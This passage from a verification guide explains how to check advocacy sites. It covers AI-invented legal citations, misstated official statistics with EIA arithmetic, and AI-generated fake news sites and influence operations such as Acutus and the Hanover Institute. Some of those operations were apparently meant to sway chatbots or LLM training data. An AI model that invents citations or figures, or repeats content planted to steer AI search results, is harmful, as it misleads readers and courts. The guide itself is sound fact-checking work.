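The Court of Justice of the European Union gives its cases numbers such as C-131/12, which readers can look up on the court's site, Curia, or on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. Many national courts in the EU use the European Case Law Identifier, a code giving the country, court, year and a serial number. Readers can search for these codes on the EU's e-Justice portal, but some countries supply far fewer decisions than others.

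### Whether the case says what the page claims

A citation can name a real case that does not support the claim. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sort false case citations into five types. They planted errors of each type in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked GPT-5, with access to legal databases and web search, to find them.

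| Error | What the checker needs | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database lookup | 100% |
| The citation leads to a case with another name | A database lookup | 97.1% |
| The quoted words are not in the case | The opinion's text | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the claim | The opinion's text, read closely | 84.0% |
| The quotation or point is not on the page cited | The opinion with its official page numbers | 18.2% |

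The last figure is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Newer models may do better on the others. The figures are rates of errors caught and do not include false alarms.

Quotations are the easiest part to check by hand. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court searched a real decision, *Ohio Valley*, for words that a lawyer's brief had attributed to it. The phrases "mere allegations", "must have considered" and "may exist" did not appear in the decision.

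Words quoted accurately from an opinion can still misrepresent the ruling, because an opinion contains much besides the holding, which is the court's answer to the legal question it had to decide. Suppose the Port Ellery campaign cites a real case, *Pennell v. City of San Jose*, 485 U.S. 1 (1988), as a Supreme Court ruling against rent control. The citation would pass every lookup, and the campaign could quote the case accurately, since Justice Scalia argued in a partial dissent that one part of San Jose's rent ordinance was unconstitutional. But the court rejected the landlords' challenge. Judges also summarise each side's arguments before ruling on them, and a careless or dishonest writer can present one of these summaries as the court's view.

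A reader should therefore find out who won, who wrote the quoted passage and whether the judge was speaking for the court. A judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit has usually decided only that the claims deserve a hearing, though campaigners may report this as a finding that the claims are true. A later court may also have overturned the decision. Paid services called citators track this, and Hicks reports that Free Law Project is building a free one.

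The US appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held lawyers to a similar standard in *LNU v. Blanche*, a 2026 decision that suspended two immigration lawyers. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the judges wrote that a competent lawyer who has confirmed that a case is real "must also read and reason".

### How many fake cases reach the courts

The best count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI had invented, usually fake citations but sometimes false quotations or other AI-generated arguments. With some exceptions, it leaves out cases where there was only an accusation. It also leaves out fake citations that no judge noticed.

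Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The legal AI company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 listed on 10 October. Charlotin says that US court records are easier to search, so the American share is probably too high. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

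The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better models. Part of the fall may disappear as older cases are added. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures account for only about 700 of them, so well over 100 must have been older cases. Liu and colleagues also found that free versions of ChatGPT had stopped improving. They tested eight generations of models on about 100 legal drafting tasks, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier models.

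In Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% of the 100 entries involve people without lawyers. Lee cautions that an entry does not prove anyone used AI. No comparable list covers websites, so the number of advocacy pages that cite invented cases is unknown.

### The National Center on Sexual Exploitation

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) is an American advocacy group that campaigns against pornography and prostitution. Its lawyers represented a woman who sued several Nevada brothels. After Judge Andrew Gordon dismissed claims in the case, they filed a motion to reconsider that a local lawyer had prepared with AI. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026), written by a harsh critic of the group, quotes at length from the order that followed.

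One of the defendants, Bistro, pointed out that some of the motion's sources did not exist, that quotations did not appear in the cases cited, and that other cases did not support the argument. NCOSE's side called this quibbling in a reply that itself contained misquotations. Bistro filed a notice about those, and about a month later NCOSE's side filed an amended motion that was supposed to fix the errors.

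The passages of the order that Masnick quotes describe two serious errors that were still in the amended motion. It cited one case, *Cross*, that does not exist, and another, *Marcum*, that does not address the point for which it was cited. The headline of Masnick's article, which says that the corrected brief "Had More Fake Cases", is broader than those passages. Gordon struck the filings and ordered NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees. Six NCOSE lawyers were on the case, and one admitted at the hearing that they had not read Bistro's objections.

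Both errors supported the same claim, that under Nevada law a contract signed under threat is void (it never had any force) rather than voidable (the victim can cancel it). The woman's new local lawyer admitted to finding no existing Nevada law to support this. The lawyer in *Mata* was also asking for rulings on a point for which he had found no real ones. A reader with time to check only one case on an advocacy page should therefore check the one the argument most depends on.

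A correction needs the same checks as the original. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. In the reply brief, the lawyer admitted "a serious error" but cited more nonexistent cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

### Why a website can keep a fake case

In court, the opposing lawyer benefits from finding a fake case and has a deadline for answering the brief. The judge can order the side that cited the case to produce the decision, and fine that side if it can't. Similarly, the lawyer who exposed the invented studies in the US health department's grant notices was suing the department.

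In the British prosecution, a fabricated citation went unchallenged until the opposing lawyers saw it. A prosecutor cited "R v J" three times in an internal record of 21 April 2026, and a more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. On 7 October, the prosecution service gave the record to the child's lawyers, who discovered that the case did not exist. The High Court heard the matter on 20 October. Its judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that this was not the first fictitious case the service had put before the court.

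Courts also miss fabricated material. The ABA Journal reports that a judge in Minneapolis found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, which did not exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* mentions two federal judges who published faulty rulings after relying on AI.

Unlike a court filing, an advocacy site has no opposing lawyer who must respond by a deadline, and nobody can order its owner to produce a copy of a cited decision. The owner can also ignore readers who write in, as happened to EFF when it complained about invented staff members. A search result confirms that a case exists only if it is the decision itself, because other pages may copy a fake citation and judges name fake cases when they penalise lawyers for citing them. A search for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", for example, now returns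 many genuine court documents about this invented case.

### Genuine cases that a search misses

If a search doesn't find a case cited to the Federal Reporter, the citation is almost certainly wrong, because the volumes are complete and widely available. Searches are much more likely to miss other kinds of cases, even when they exist.

**Unpublished opinions** are rulings that a court did not select for the printed volumes. Lawyers often cite them by a number from a paid database, such as 2019 WL 4639462 (WL stands for Westlaw). Free lookup tools may not recognise the number, but the court and date should lead to the docket, so being unpublished doesn't explain why a case can't be found. One of the fake cases in *Mata* had a citation ending in "-U", which Illinois courts use to mark an unpublished order. A search of the court's records would have exposed it.

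State trial rulings are seldom published in reporters, and many exist only in the court's files. The Port Ellery campaign cites *Delmar Tenants' Union v. Town of Port Ellery* by only a year and a docket number, so a search on CourtListener would probably find nothing even if the case were real. The clerk of the local court can search by the docket number and by both parties' names. If the number belongs to an unrelated case and neither name appears in that year's index, the reader can conclude that the case was invented.

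**Sealed cases** are closed to the public, and a clerk may be unable to confirm that one exists. Sealing is rarely a good explanation for why a case cited on a website can't be found, because the site's owner would have to say how they read the ruling.

**Cases with several names** cause the most avoidable mistakes. An appeal can reverse the order of the parties, and a lawsuit against an official changes name when someone else takes the job. *J.D. v. Azar*, the case that appears on the page cited for "Varghese", was *Garza v. Hargan* in the trial court. Abbreviations can also cause errors in software. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a checker that marked a genuine *Detroit Free Press* case invalid because one version of the name used "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and the other spelled it out. Searching by docket number, or by volume and page alone, avoids the problem.

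## Figures that do not match the primary record

A false figure is harder to notice than a false case citation, which usually leads to a page about a different case. The source of a false figure is usually a real agency that publishes data on the subject, and the link may even open the right dataset, so a reader has to check the number itself to find the error. For example, the Port Ellery campaign claimed that rents rose 41%, but the housing department's table gives 14%.

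If the source doesn't exist, the checks for missing studies apply. If the citation only links to the agency's home page, the reader has to find the table without help.

### How models get official figures wrong

Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, tested ChatGPT on the International Monetary Fund's own data. They asked it 25 times for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) gives the results:

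| How they asked | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| With the publication itself loaded into ChatGPT | 5 | 14% |

The percentages presumably refer to the 56 individual figures in each table, since ten requests can't produce a score of 34% if each table counts as either right or wrong. Five requests are too few to show that loading the publication made things worse, but doing so clearly didn't solve the problem.

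The IMF (2025) had already described the same failure in its magazine. Most of the numbers the models gave were close but wrong, which the article calls arguably more dangerous than wild errors because they are harder to spot. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Older statistics seem to be difficult too. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* describes a test that asked several chatbots for the UK's gross domestic product in 1973. Most got it wrong or refused to answer.

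A model can also change a number in the text it is given. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave an LLM a text with an altered drug dosage, and the LLM sometimes "corrected" the dosage to another value. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of a model that puts Philippine growth in 2024 at 6% when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. Since 6% could be an honest rounding of 5.7%, the claim would be plainly false only if it read 6.0%.

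To fix this, Tebrake and colleagues have the model write a query to the agency's database, which then returns the published number. Readers can do something similar by asking a chatbot which table would hold a figure and then opening the table themselves.

### Checking a figure

1. **Work out what the figure measures.** This means the quantity, unit, place and period and, for a percentage, what it is a percentage of. "Rents rose 41% in four years" doesn't say which four years, or whether it covers all tenants or only new leases.
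2. **Find the dataset that would hold it.** This is normally the named agency's. If the page names no agency, the reader can ask who would have to collect such a number, such as a tax office or central bank. FRED, a free database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gathers economic series from many agencies and names the source of each.
3. **Find the table or series.** The notes under a table are worth reading first, because they define its terms.
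4. **Compare the numbers for the same place and period.** If they differ, the claimed figure may be in the next row or column, which suggests a misreading.
5. **Test the honest explanations.** The table below lists the common ones, with examples from Port Ellery where they help.

| Explanation | How it changes a figure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Agencies publish early estimates and correct them later | Look at the release that was current when the page appeared; FRED's sister site ALFRED keeps old versions of many series |
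| Rounding | 14.4% becomes 14%, or "one in seven" | Round the official figure the same way |
| Definition | Rents on new leases can rise faster than rents that existing tenants pay | Read the notes and look for a related table |
| Total or per person | The town's total rent bill grows when more tenants arrive, even if no one's rent goes up | Divide by the number of tenants |
| Fiscal or calendar year | The US government's fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024 | Add up the months or quarters |

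None of these is likely to turn 14% into 41%, except perhaps a very different definition of rent. The digits are reversed, so someone may have mistyped the number.

### A worked example with real data

Suppose a campaign against a wind farm near Port Ellery publishes this invented sentence: "Wind supplied just 7.4% of US electricity in 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration."

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the US government's energy statistics agency. Its *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* gives the total electricity generated in 2025 as about 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) and wind's share as about 11%. Utility Dive, reporting on EIA's data, gives wind's output as 464,000 gigawatt-hours, or 464 billion kWh.

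464 ÷ 4,429 = 10.5%

The campaign's figure is about three percentage points too low. The obvious innocent explanation is that the writer divided by a different total, since EIA publishes several.

| Total for 2025 | Billion kWh | Wind's share |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants of at least one megawatt ("utility scale") | 4,429 | 10.5% |
| The same plus small-scale solar, mostly on rooftops | 4,522 | 10.3% |
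| The electric power sector, which leaves out factories and other businesses that generate their own power | 4,260 | 10.9% |
| Electricity sold to customers | 4,058 | 11.4% |

The power-sector total comes from EIA's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026). pv magazine (2026) gives wind's share as 10.3% because it includes small-scale solar in the total. EIA's "about 11%" could come from the power-sector total, or from rounding 10.48% to 10.5% and then to 11%. All these figures are defensible, so a reader who found 10.3% on one site and 11% on another would be wrong to accuse either site of inventing its figure.

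None of the totals gives 7.4%. For that, the country would have had to generate about 6,270 billion kWh, 39% more than the largest total in the table. The other explanations fail too:

- **Capacity.** This is the most that power plants could produce at any one moment, and people often confuse it with generation. Wind had about 12% of US capacity, so this mistake would have made the figure too high.
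- **Revision.** EIA's 2025 data are preliminary, but a revision would have to remove 29% of the year's wind power.
- **Fiscal year.** Fiscal 2025 shares nine months with calendar 2025, and wind generated almost as much in 2024 (452 billion kWh, according to pv magazine).
- **An older year.** EIA's page puts wind's share at less than 1% in 1990, so it must have passed through 7.4% at some point. The writer may have put a new date on an old figure.

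The last possibility might explain where the number came from, but the number would still be false for 2025. The reader can say that EIA's data contradict the claim without knowing whether a model invented the figure or a person copied it from an old leaflet.

The same arithmetic can clear a genuine claim. North American Clean Energy's *Renewables were 26% of U.S. electrical generation and 36% of installed capacity* gives renewable energy 25.7% of US generation in 2025, while EIA's page gives 24%. A trade publication has an obvious reason to exaggerate. But EIA's 24% leaves out small-scale solar, which generated 93 billion kWh. Adding this to both the renewable output and the total gives

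(0.24 × 4,429 + 93) ÷ (4,429 + 93) = 25.6%

which matches 25.7%, since EIA had rounded its 24%. The headline's 36% of capacity is harder to reproduce. EIA's page gives 31.5%, and adding small-scale solar raises this only to 34.5%. The rest may come from a different measure of capacity, because EIA publishes three, but a careful reader would ask the publication before repeating the number.

### Suspicious patterns

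A few patterns make a figure worth checking early, though genuine figures often show them too.

A model can write "Rents rose 13.7%" as easily as a whole number, so the decimal place doesn't show that someone looked the figure up. A missing table name or date is very weak evidence of fabrication on its own, because newspapers and honest campaigners often leave out table names. The figure becomes more suspicious when the writer can't supply the table on request.

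A fabricated figure may be for a category the agency does not publish. EIA publishes how much electricity each fuel generates and how much households buy, but the grid mixes power from all sources. A claim that "EIA data show wind supplies 4% of household electricity" (another invented example) therefore probably does not come from a published table. But the writer may have estimated the figure from two real tables, or found it in a one-off report or a special table the agency prepared for researchers.

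Rounding causes small gaps between a total and the sum of its parts, and larger gaps can be honest mistakes. EIA's figures for electricity sold to four types of customer add up to 4,057 billion kWh, while its total is 4,058. On the same page, the shares of generating capacity for natural gas, renewables, coal, nuclear, petroleum and other sources add up to 103.7%. Rounding six numbers to one decimal place can't add more than 0.3 points, so EIA has probably counted something twice or copied a number wrongly.

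The page also misstates solar capacity at the end of 2025 as "about 151 MW", followed in brackets by the correct figure, 151 million kW, which is a thousand times larger. A campaign that quoted 151 MW would be publishing a badly wrong number copied faithfully from the primary record. A reader who finds an absurd figure should therefore compare it with a second official table before blaming the site.

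### The Editorial

When a figure has no official dataset behind it, the reader has to check the things it counts. On 25 June 2026, the news site The Editorial published "The Ghost Paper That Ate Alabama", a false story that a media company had bought 47 of the state's weekly newspapers, replaced their reporters with AI and closed them all.

The story was full of small, exact details. One described a retired teacher in Grove Hill who printed a newsletter at home for 73 subscribers, each paying $20 a year, and lost money on every issue. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the story, because the numbers are consistent. If the newsletter was weekly, each subscriber paid about 38 cents a copy, and a few laser-printed pages could cost more than that.

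The story fooled people who know the subject, including a blogger on the board of Tiny News Collective, which supports new local newsrooms. The blogger's post, *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, now opens with an apology and thanks to Damon Kiesow for pointing out the problem. In a later post, *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, the blogger recalled that the story "seemed to be well-cited".

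Some of the newspapers the story named were still publishing. BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026), by Tom Arenberg, who teaches news media at the University of Alabama, gives the example of the *Shelby County Reporter*. Boone Newsmedia still owned the paper, which won a state press award for the 20th year in a row two days after the story appeared. Calling any of the newspapers named would have been a better test than reading the story closely, because one surviving paper is enough to show that the count is wrong.

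Comparing the claim with national figures would also have raised doubts. Researchers at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism counted 136 newspaper closures nationwide in a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way*. The Editorial reported that one company had closed more than a third of that number in one state without anyone noticing. The story placed the closures about a year before the period Medill counted, so the comparison is rough, and it shows only that the claim was surprising, not that it was false.

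The Editorial removed the story after a few days, citing "fabricated specifics not supported by sources" in an editor's note, and by 9 July the whole site was gone. Nobody has established why it existed. The blogger suspects it was meant to plant pro-Chinese propaganda in LLM training data and ran stories about journalism to attract links from trusted sites, but admits that this is only a theory.

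### How a copied figure gains sources

Links to The Editorial's story made it look better supported, whatever the motive. The blogger left the original post up below the apology, so a search for the teacher and the 73 subscribers can still lead to a respectable site that repeats both details. A reader who skips the apology might count the post as a second source.

Copying can make one invented figure look like a consensus. A site makes up a figure, a second site cites the first, and a third cites both. Every link works and every linked page contains the number, so each citation passes the usual checks, even though they all trace back to the same invention. A chatbot repeating the figure is not further evidence if it has read the same pages, as ChatGPT had with the imitation local news sites in Huo's report.

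DeSmog's *AI ‘Slop’ Websites Are Publishing Climate Science Denial* reports that in June 2025 the news aggregator MSN carried an article from a site called Climate Cosmos, which claimed that 65% of "surveyed climate professionals" preferred "pragmatic, solution-focused messaging" to frightening warnings. The article credited the finding to the Global Climate Research Institute, which doesn't exist. Another aggregator, Newsbreak, also carried the article, so a reader could have found the figure in three places, all copies of one text.

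The Heartland Institute, the European Institute for Climate and Energy, the blog Watts Up With That and the *American Spectator* all cited Climate Cosmos, and the campaign group CFACT reprinted one of its articles. DeSmog doesn't link any of them to the 65% figure, and they may have cited other articles, which may have been accurate. Still, they were relying on a site that had published a survey by an invented institute, and a reader who trusted CFACT would have had little reason to look further.

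The site's director, Matthias Binder, told DeSmog that the site had taken the articles offline and was tightening its checks. MSN's copies disappeared in July. Deleting an original can make a false figure harder to trace, because the surviving copies no longer lead back to it.

To find where a figure started, a reader can work backwards:

1. **Search for the number with two or three distinctive words**, such as "65 percent" and "climate professionals", then try other forms, such as "65%" and "nearly two thirds".
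2. **Follow each page's own citation** and note where it leads. Pages that all lead to the same place count as one source.
3. **Put the rest in order of date.** Site owners can change the date printed on a page, but the Wayback Machine's earliest copy shows that the page existed by then.
4. **Compare the wording.** Pages that share an unusual phrase or the same mistake probably copied it. The claim may also grow as it travels, for example from "65% of surveyed climate professionals" to "65% of climate scientists".
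5. **Stop at a primary record, or at a page that cites nothing.** If the trail ends at a dataset, the reader can compare the numbers. If it ends at an article with no source, all the later pages are no better than that article.

Most copied figures are harmless. Utility Dive, trade magazines and campaign pages all copy a figure for wind power that can be traced to EIA's data. The 65% figure, by contrast, can be traced only to an institute with no address, staff or survey. The institute's name may be garbled, so the reader should search for surveys of climate scientists by real institutes before calling the figure invented.

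## Who runs the site, how it is made, and what AI-text detectors add

Besides checking an advocacy site's sources, a reader can ask who writes the site, who owns it and how it produces its articles. The answers can expose a site even when all its sources are real.

### Invented staff

According to the Harvard Chan School, legitimate sites give detailed information about their parent company or funder, leadership, mission and ethical practices. But anyone can now invent such details in minutes. Drew Chapin, founder of an online reputation firm in Philadelphia, demonstrated this for a reporter. Given a $10 domain name and a short prompt, an AI assistant took 15 minutes to produce a local news site with a mission statement, a set of articles and a team of made-up reporters with biographies and email addresses.

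One of Chapin's sites was the South Florida Standard. WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), an investigation by The Florida Trib, reports that the site's editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, and her team did not exist. AI generated their photographs and biographies, which presented Delgado as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. The site published three stories a day, weekends included, and four on Easter Sunday. AI had rewritten them from articles by real news outlets, apparently Florida Politics in particular, so a reader who checked only the facts and quotations might have found little wrong.

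The reporters had almost no history outside the site. A few had social media profiles, all created in early 2026, with no posts and no followers. A single reporter with no outside history may be a recent graduate or someone who uses a pen name for safety, but it is much harder to explain why an editor-in-chief and a whole newsroom would have none.

Searching for the names could also mislead, because some belonged to real people. At least nine "reporters" on the Standard and two sister sites shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The site's administrators said that AI had generated the names at random and that any matches were coincidental. That is hard to believe, because at times in 2023 every reporter on the home page of one sister site, the San Francisco Download, shared a name with someone convicted of fraud. One of these people was Chapin, who had pleaded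 guilty to defrauding investors.

Chapin's firm helps clients push unwelcome search results off the first page, and a stream of harmless articles under a client's name would do that. He called the sites an experiment in how search engines rank pages and would neither confirm nor deny having any particular client.

A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, will often reveal a staff photograph stolen from someone else. A generated face has no earlier copies to find, so an empty result doesn't show that the person is real.

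Bylines can be false even on sites with real journalists. The Philadelphia news site Billy Penn found that at least three journalists at centraljersey.com had stories on their author pages that they did not write, as reported in Deck (2026), *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* Bylines can also become unreliable after a site is sold. Press Gazette, which keeps a list of such cases, summarises Futurism's investigation of Brown Brothers Media, which bought established sites and largely replaced dozens of their writers with AI. The company's Justin Brown admitted that until May 2026 some bylines "did not identify real people". To check a byline in either case, a reader would have to ask the journalist or compare the author's page with archived copies from before the change.

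### Borrowed experts

The International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel, listed real people on its site, including famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, the US think tank where Brandt works, none of whom had ever heard of the institute. The site names UNICEF, the UN children's agency, as a partner, which UNICEF denies. The institute attacked the press coverage in an unsigned statement that did not mention UNICEF's denial.

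OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains how the site got its research. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely belonging to people in Russia, that were used to write social media posts promoting the institute. Its investigators then sampled 36 articles that the site had credited to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington. The Burke site credited it to Kate Howell, supposedly an expert at that institute, and illustrated it with a photograph of the real Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry.

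Three quick checks would have exposed this article. The Migration Policy Institute's staff list would not include Howell, a reverse image search might find the 2017 speaker page with the same photograph, and a search for any distinctive sentence would lead to the original. In general, an affiliation should be confirmed through the expert or partner, because a site can list anyone.

Some of the operators may have tried to create records that such a search would find. Meta, which removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram, said these operators tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting platforms. Anyone can upload a paper to many of these platforms, so finding a paper there is weak evidence that its author exists.

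OpenAI could not establish how the operators in Russia were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. It also found that its models had not generated the site's articles. An AI-text detector would probably have correctly labelled most of them as human-written, since the institute had taken them from human authors.

### Owners and registers

The name of a site's hidden owner may still appear in a public record. No single record is complete, so several are worth checking.

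| Record | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration lookup | When someone registered the site's name, and sometimes who | Privacy services hide most owners, and a buyer can take over an old name |
| Wayback Machine | The first saved copy, and staff or owners since removed | It may have few copies of a small site |
| Privacy policy, terms and page footer | The operator's legal name | These may name nobody, or a company that exists only on paper |
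| Meta's and Google's advertising libraries | Who paid to promote the site | They are useful only if the site advertises |
| Company and charity registers | Directors, address, sometimes accounts | Some US states do not record a company's owners |
| Lobbying registers | Who pays a firm to lobby, and on what | Ordinary public relations work usually doesn't count as lobbying |
| US foreign-agent register | Foreign clients, contracts, payments and copies of the material | It covers only US activity, and only by those who register |

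*Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites* (Legum, 2026) uses advertising records to identify the group behind a site. The Alaska Navigator called itself independent news and published flattering articles about Senator Dan Sullivan, a Republican in a close race. Disclaimers on its Meta ads showed that they were paid for by One Nation, a group that works with the Senate Republicans' main fundraising committee. A search for One Nation's other ads led to five more sites, in Maine, Ohio, Iowa, Georgia and New Hampshire. The group had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 promoting the network.

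The Navigator's footer named One Nation, but in small, faint type. The advertisements named One Nation as the payer but not as the site's owner. One Nation doesn't have to disclose its donors, so the funding can't be traced further.

The site's dates were also inconsistent, because its domain was registered on 20 March 2026 but it carried an article from January. A site that has moved from another address can legitimately have articles older than its domain, and the Wayback Machine will usually have copies at the old address. But this site's source code showed that the January article was added with FakerPress, a tool for filling websites with dummy content. Legum doesn't say whether a model wrote any of the articles, but that matters little to a voter who wants to know whether the Navigator is independent.

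Other sites disclose less about who runs them. The Markup (2026) investigated the California Courier, whose website has no information about its owner, although its Facebook page says "Our mission is transparency." Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had earlier found a group of similar "local" sites that named their parent, Lincoln Media, deep in their privacy policies. Their report did not mention the Courier, and a resemblance to those sites does not prove common ownership.

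The owner of the pro-Democratic imitation news sites that Huo described for NPR in October 2026 was also unknown. The two parties' networks would look much alike to a voter. A reader who can't find a site's owner has a fair reason not to rely on its reporting, because the site hides who owns it, but can't say which campaign or group is responsible.

### Shared code

Browsers can display a page's source code, which may contain the name of a web developer, an analytics account number or notes that the owner forgot to remove. Two sites that share an analytics account probably have the same operator, but a shared design may only mean that both use a popular template.

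The Florida Trib asked Casey Frechette, a journalism professor with two decades of experience in web development, to examine the South Florida Standard's code. Frechette found that the Standard, the Charleston Sentinel and the San Francisco Download came from the same source code and contained links to Chapin's firm, The Discoverability Company. He was "99% confident" that one operator managed all three. Until then, the administrators had refused to identify themselves and said the site had no corporate owner. Chapin later acknowledged responsibility and said he had set up 17 such sites.

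Chapin described the project as a six-month experiment, but archived copies of the San Francisco Download go back to 2023. The operators removed staff biographies after the reporters began asking questions, and then took the Standard offline. Investigators should therefore save a site's staff, ownership and article pages in the Wayback Machine before contacting the owner.

### Acutus

The fullest evidence of how an AI-written advocacy site works comes from The Wire by Acutus. It launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects including AI policy, Senate races, pharmacy reform and cryptocurrency. It called its articles "expert-sourced journalism", but had no masthead, bylines or named editors.

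In April 2026 Nathan Clavin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, received an email from Michael Chen, a supposed Acutus reporter, asking for comment. The email gave the article's full title, framed the subject in loaded terms and offered only written questions. It came from a general address, and there was no trace online of a Michael Chen at Acutus. The campaign group PauseAI had received an email under the same name in February about what the email called "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

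Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston describes running all 94 articles through Pangram, the detector used for NewsGuard's list. It labelled 69% fully AI-generated, 28% partly AI-generated, and only three articles human.

The site's code was stronger evidence. Acutus was a web application that sent the code for its private editing screens to every visitor's browser along with the public pages. Visitors could not see those screens on the site, but they could read the labels in the code. One form had a box for "AI Background Context", to be used in writing the story, and another for questions that an "AI interviewer" might ask. A button read "Generate Story Draft". Other tools extracted quotations from research notes and put the draft through an automated editorial review.

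A data feed, also open to anyone, contained the review records for each article. The AI reviewer listed problems and suggested changes, and each one was accepted or dismissed, presumably by a person. The median time from the first decision on an article to the last was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds later. Acutus published 42 of the articles despite an overall verdict of "needs_revision" from the AI reviewer. Some records also kept the text as it was before it was changed, under the name "aiOriginalText".

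The 44 seconds do not include any reading done before the first decision, so an editor could have read each draft carefully beforehand. That is unlikely, because Acutus published 42 articles against the reviewer's advice. The form, the button and the saved AI drafts leave little doubt about how Acutus made its articles.

The code did not identify the owner. Johnston argues that the money may have come from Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm a16z largely finance. The argument has three steps:

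1. **Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, runs Acutus.** Only four posts on Twitter had linked to the site, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Many articles favoured the interests of firms and trade groups on Novus's client list. One quoted Hynes as a source without mentioning any connection.
2. **Targeted Victory paid for the articles about AI.** This consulting firm is on Novus's client list, and the AI articles, about 15% of the total, repeat arguments that its allies make.
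3. **Leading the Future was behind Targeted Victory.** The consulting firm's chief executive co-founded the fund.

The evidence for the first step is circumstantial but fairly good. The other two rest on a client list, a shared founder and similar opinions, with no contract, invoice or admission. If a reader gave the first step a 90% chance and each later step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain would have a 32% chance. Johnston writes "If I'm right" in the article, though the headline says that the fund "appears to be" paying. Johnston also has a stake, having accused the same political network of running an anonymous Twitter account against him. That doesn't cast doubt on the findings about the code, which any visitor could check at the time.

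Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that Leading the Future and OpenAI have distanced themselves from the site, but does not quote their replies. It says they could be doing damage control or telling the truth, because a chain of funds, consultants and agencies lets the people at the top know little about what happens at the bottom. Neither article includes a response from Hynes or Novus. Acutus stopped publishing after the exposure.

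Checking Acutus's sources would probably not have exposed it. Many of its quotations came word for word from material already on the web, so a search would have found the speaker and the original. At least one source, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, had answered the site's questions. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "pleased to share my thoughts" with a group of independent journalists, apparently unaware that the interviewer was software. The AI-policy lawyer's experience suggests that searching for the reporter before answering is a better check.

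Some sources in the articles could not be checked. Several pieces quoted an unnamed Republican staffer or strategist, in a few cases described as close to the Senate's leaders, whose remarks suited whichever interest the article favoured. Newspapers use unnamed sources too, but readers who trust those sources are trusting a named reporter and editor, and Acutus had neither.

### The Hanover Institute

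Knowing that a model wrote a site, or even who paid for it, does not settle whether its claims are true. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy publishes reports on Israel, antisemitism and the Palestinians under titles such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" It published at least 100 articles in just over a week, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). By August it was sometimes publishing more than 30 reports a day.

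404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes tests in which Pangram classed three articles as entirely AI-written except for their bibliographies, which it classed as human. Common Dreams reports a separate test by Responsible Statecraft, in which GPTZero flagged 11 of 12 randomly chosen articles as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence.

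The detector result for the bibliographies does not show that a person compiled them. A bibliography is mostly titles and names, and people wrote the titles of any real works it lists, so a detector would register human phrasing in those titles even if a chatbot had made the list.

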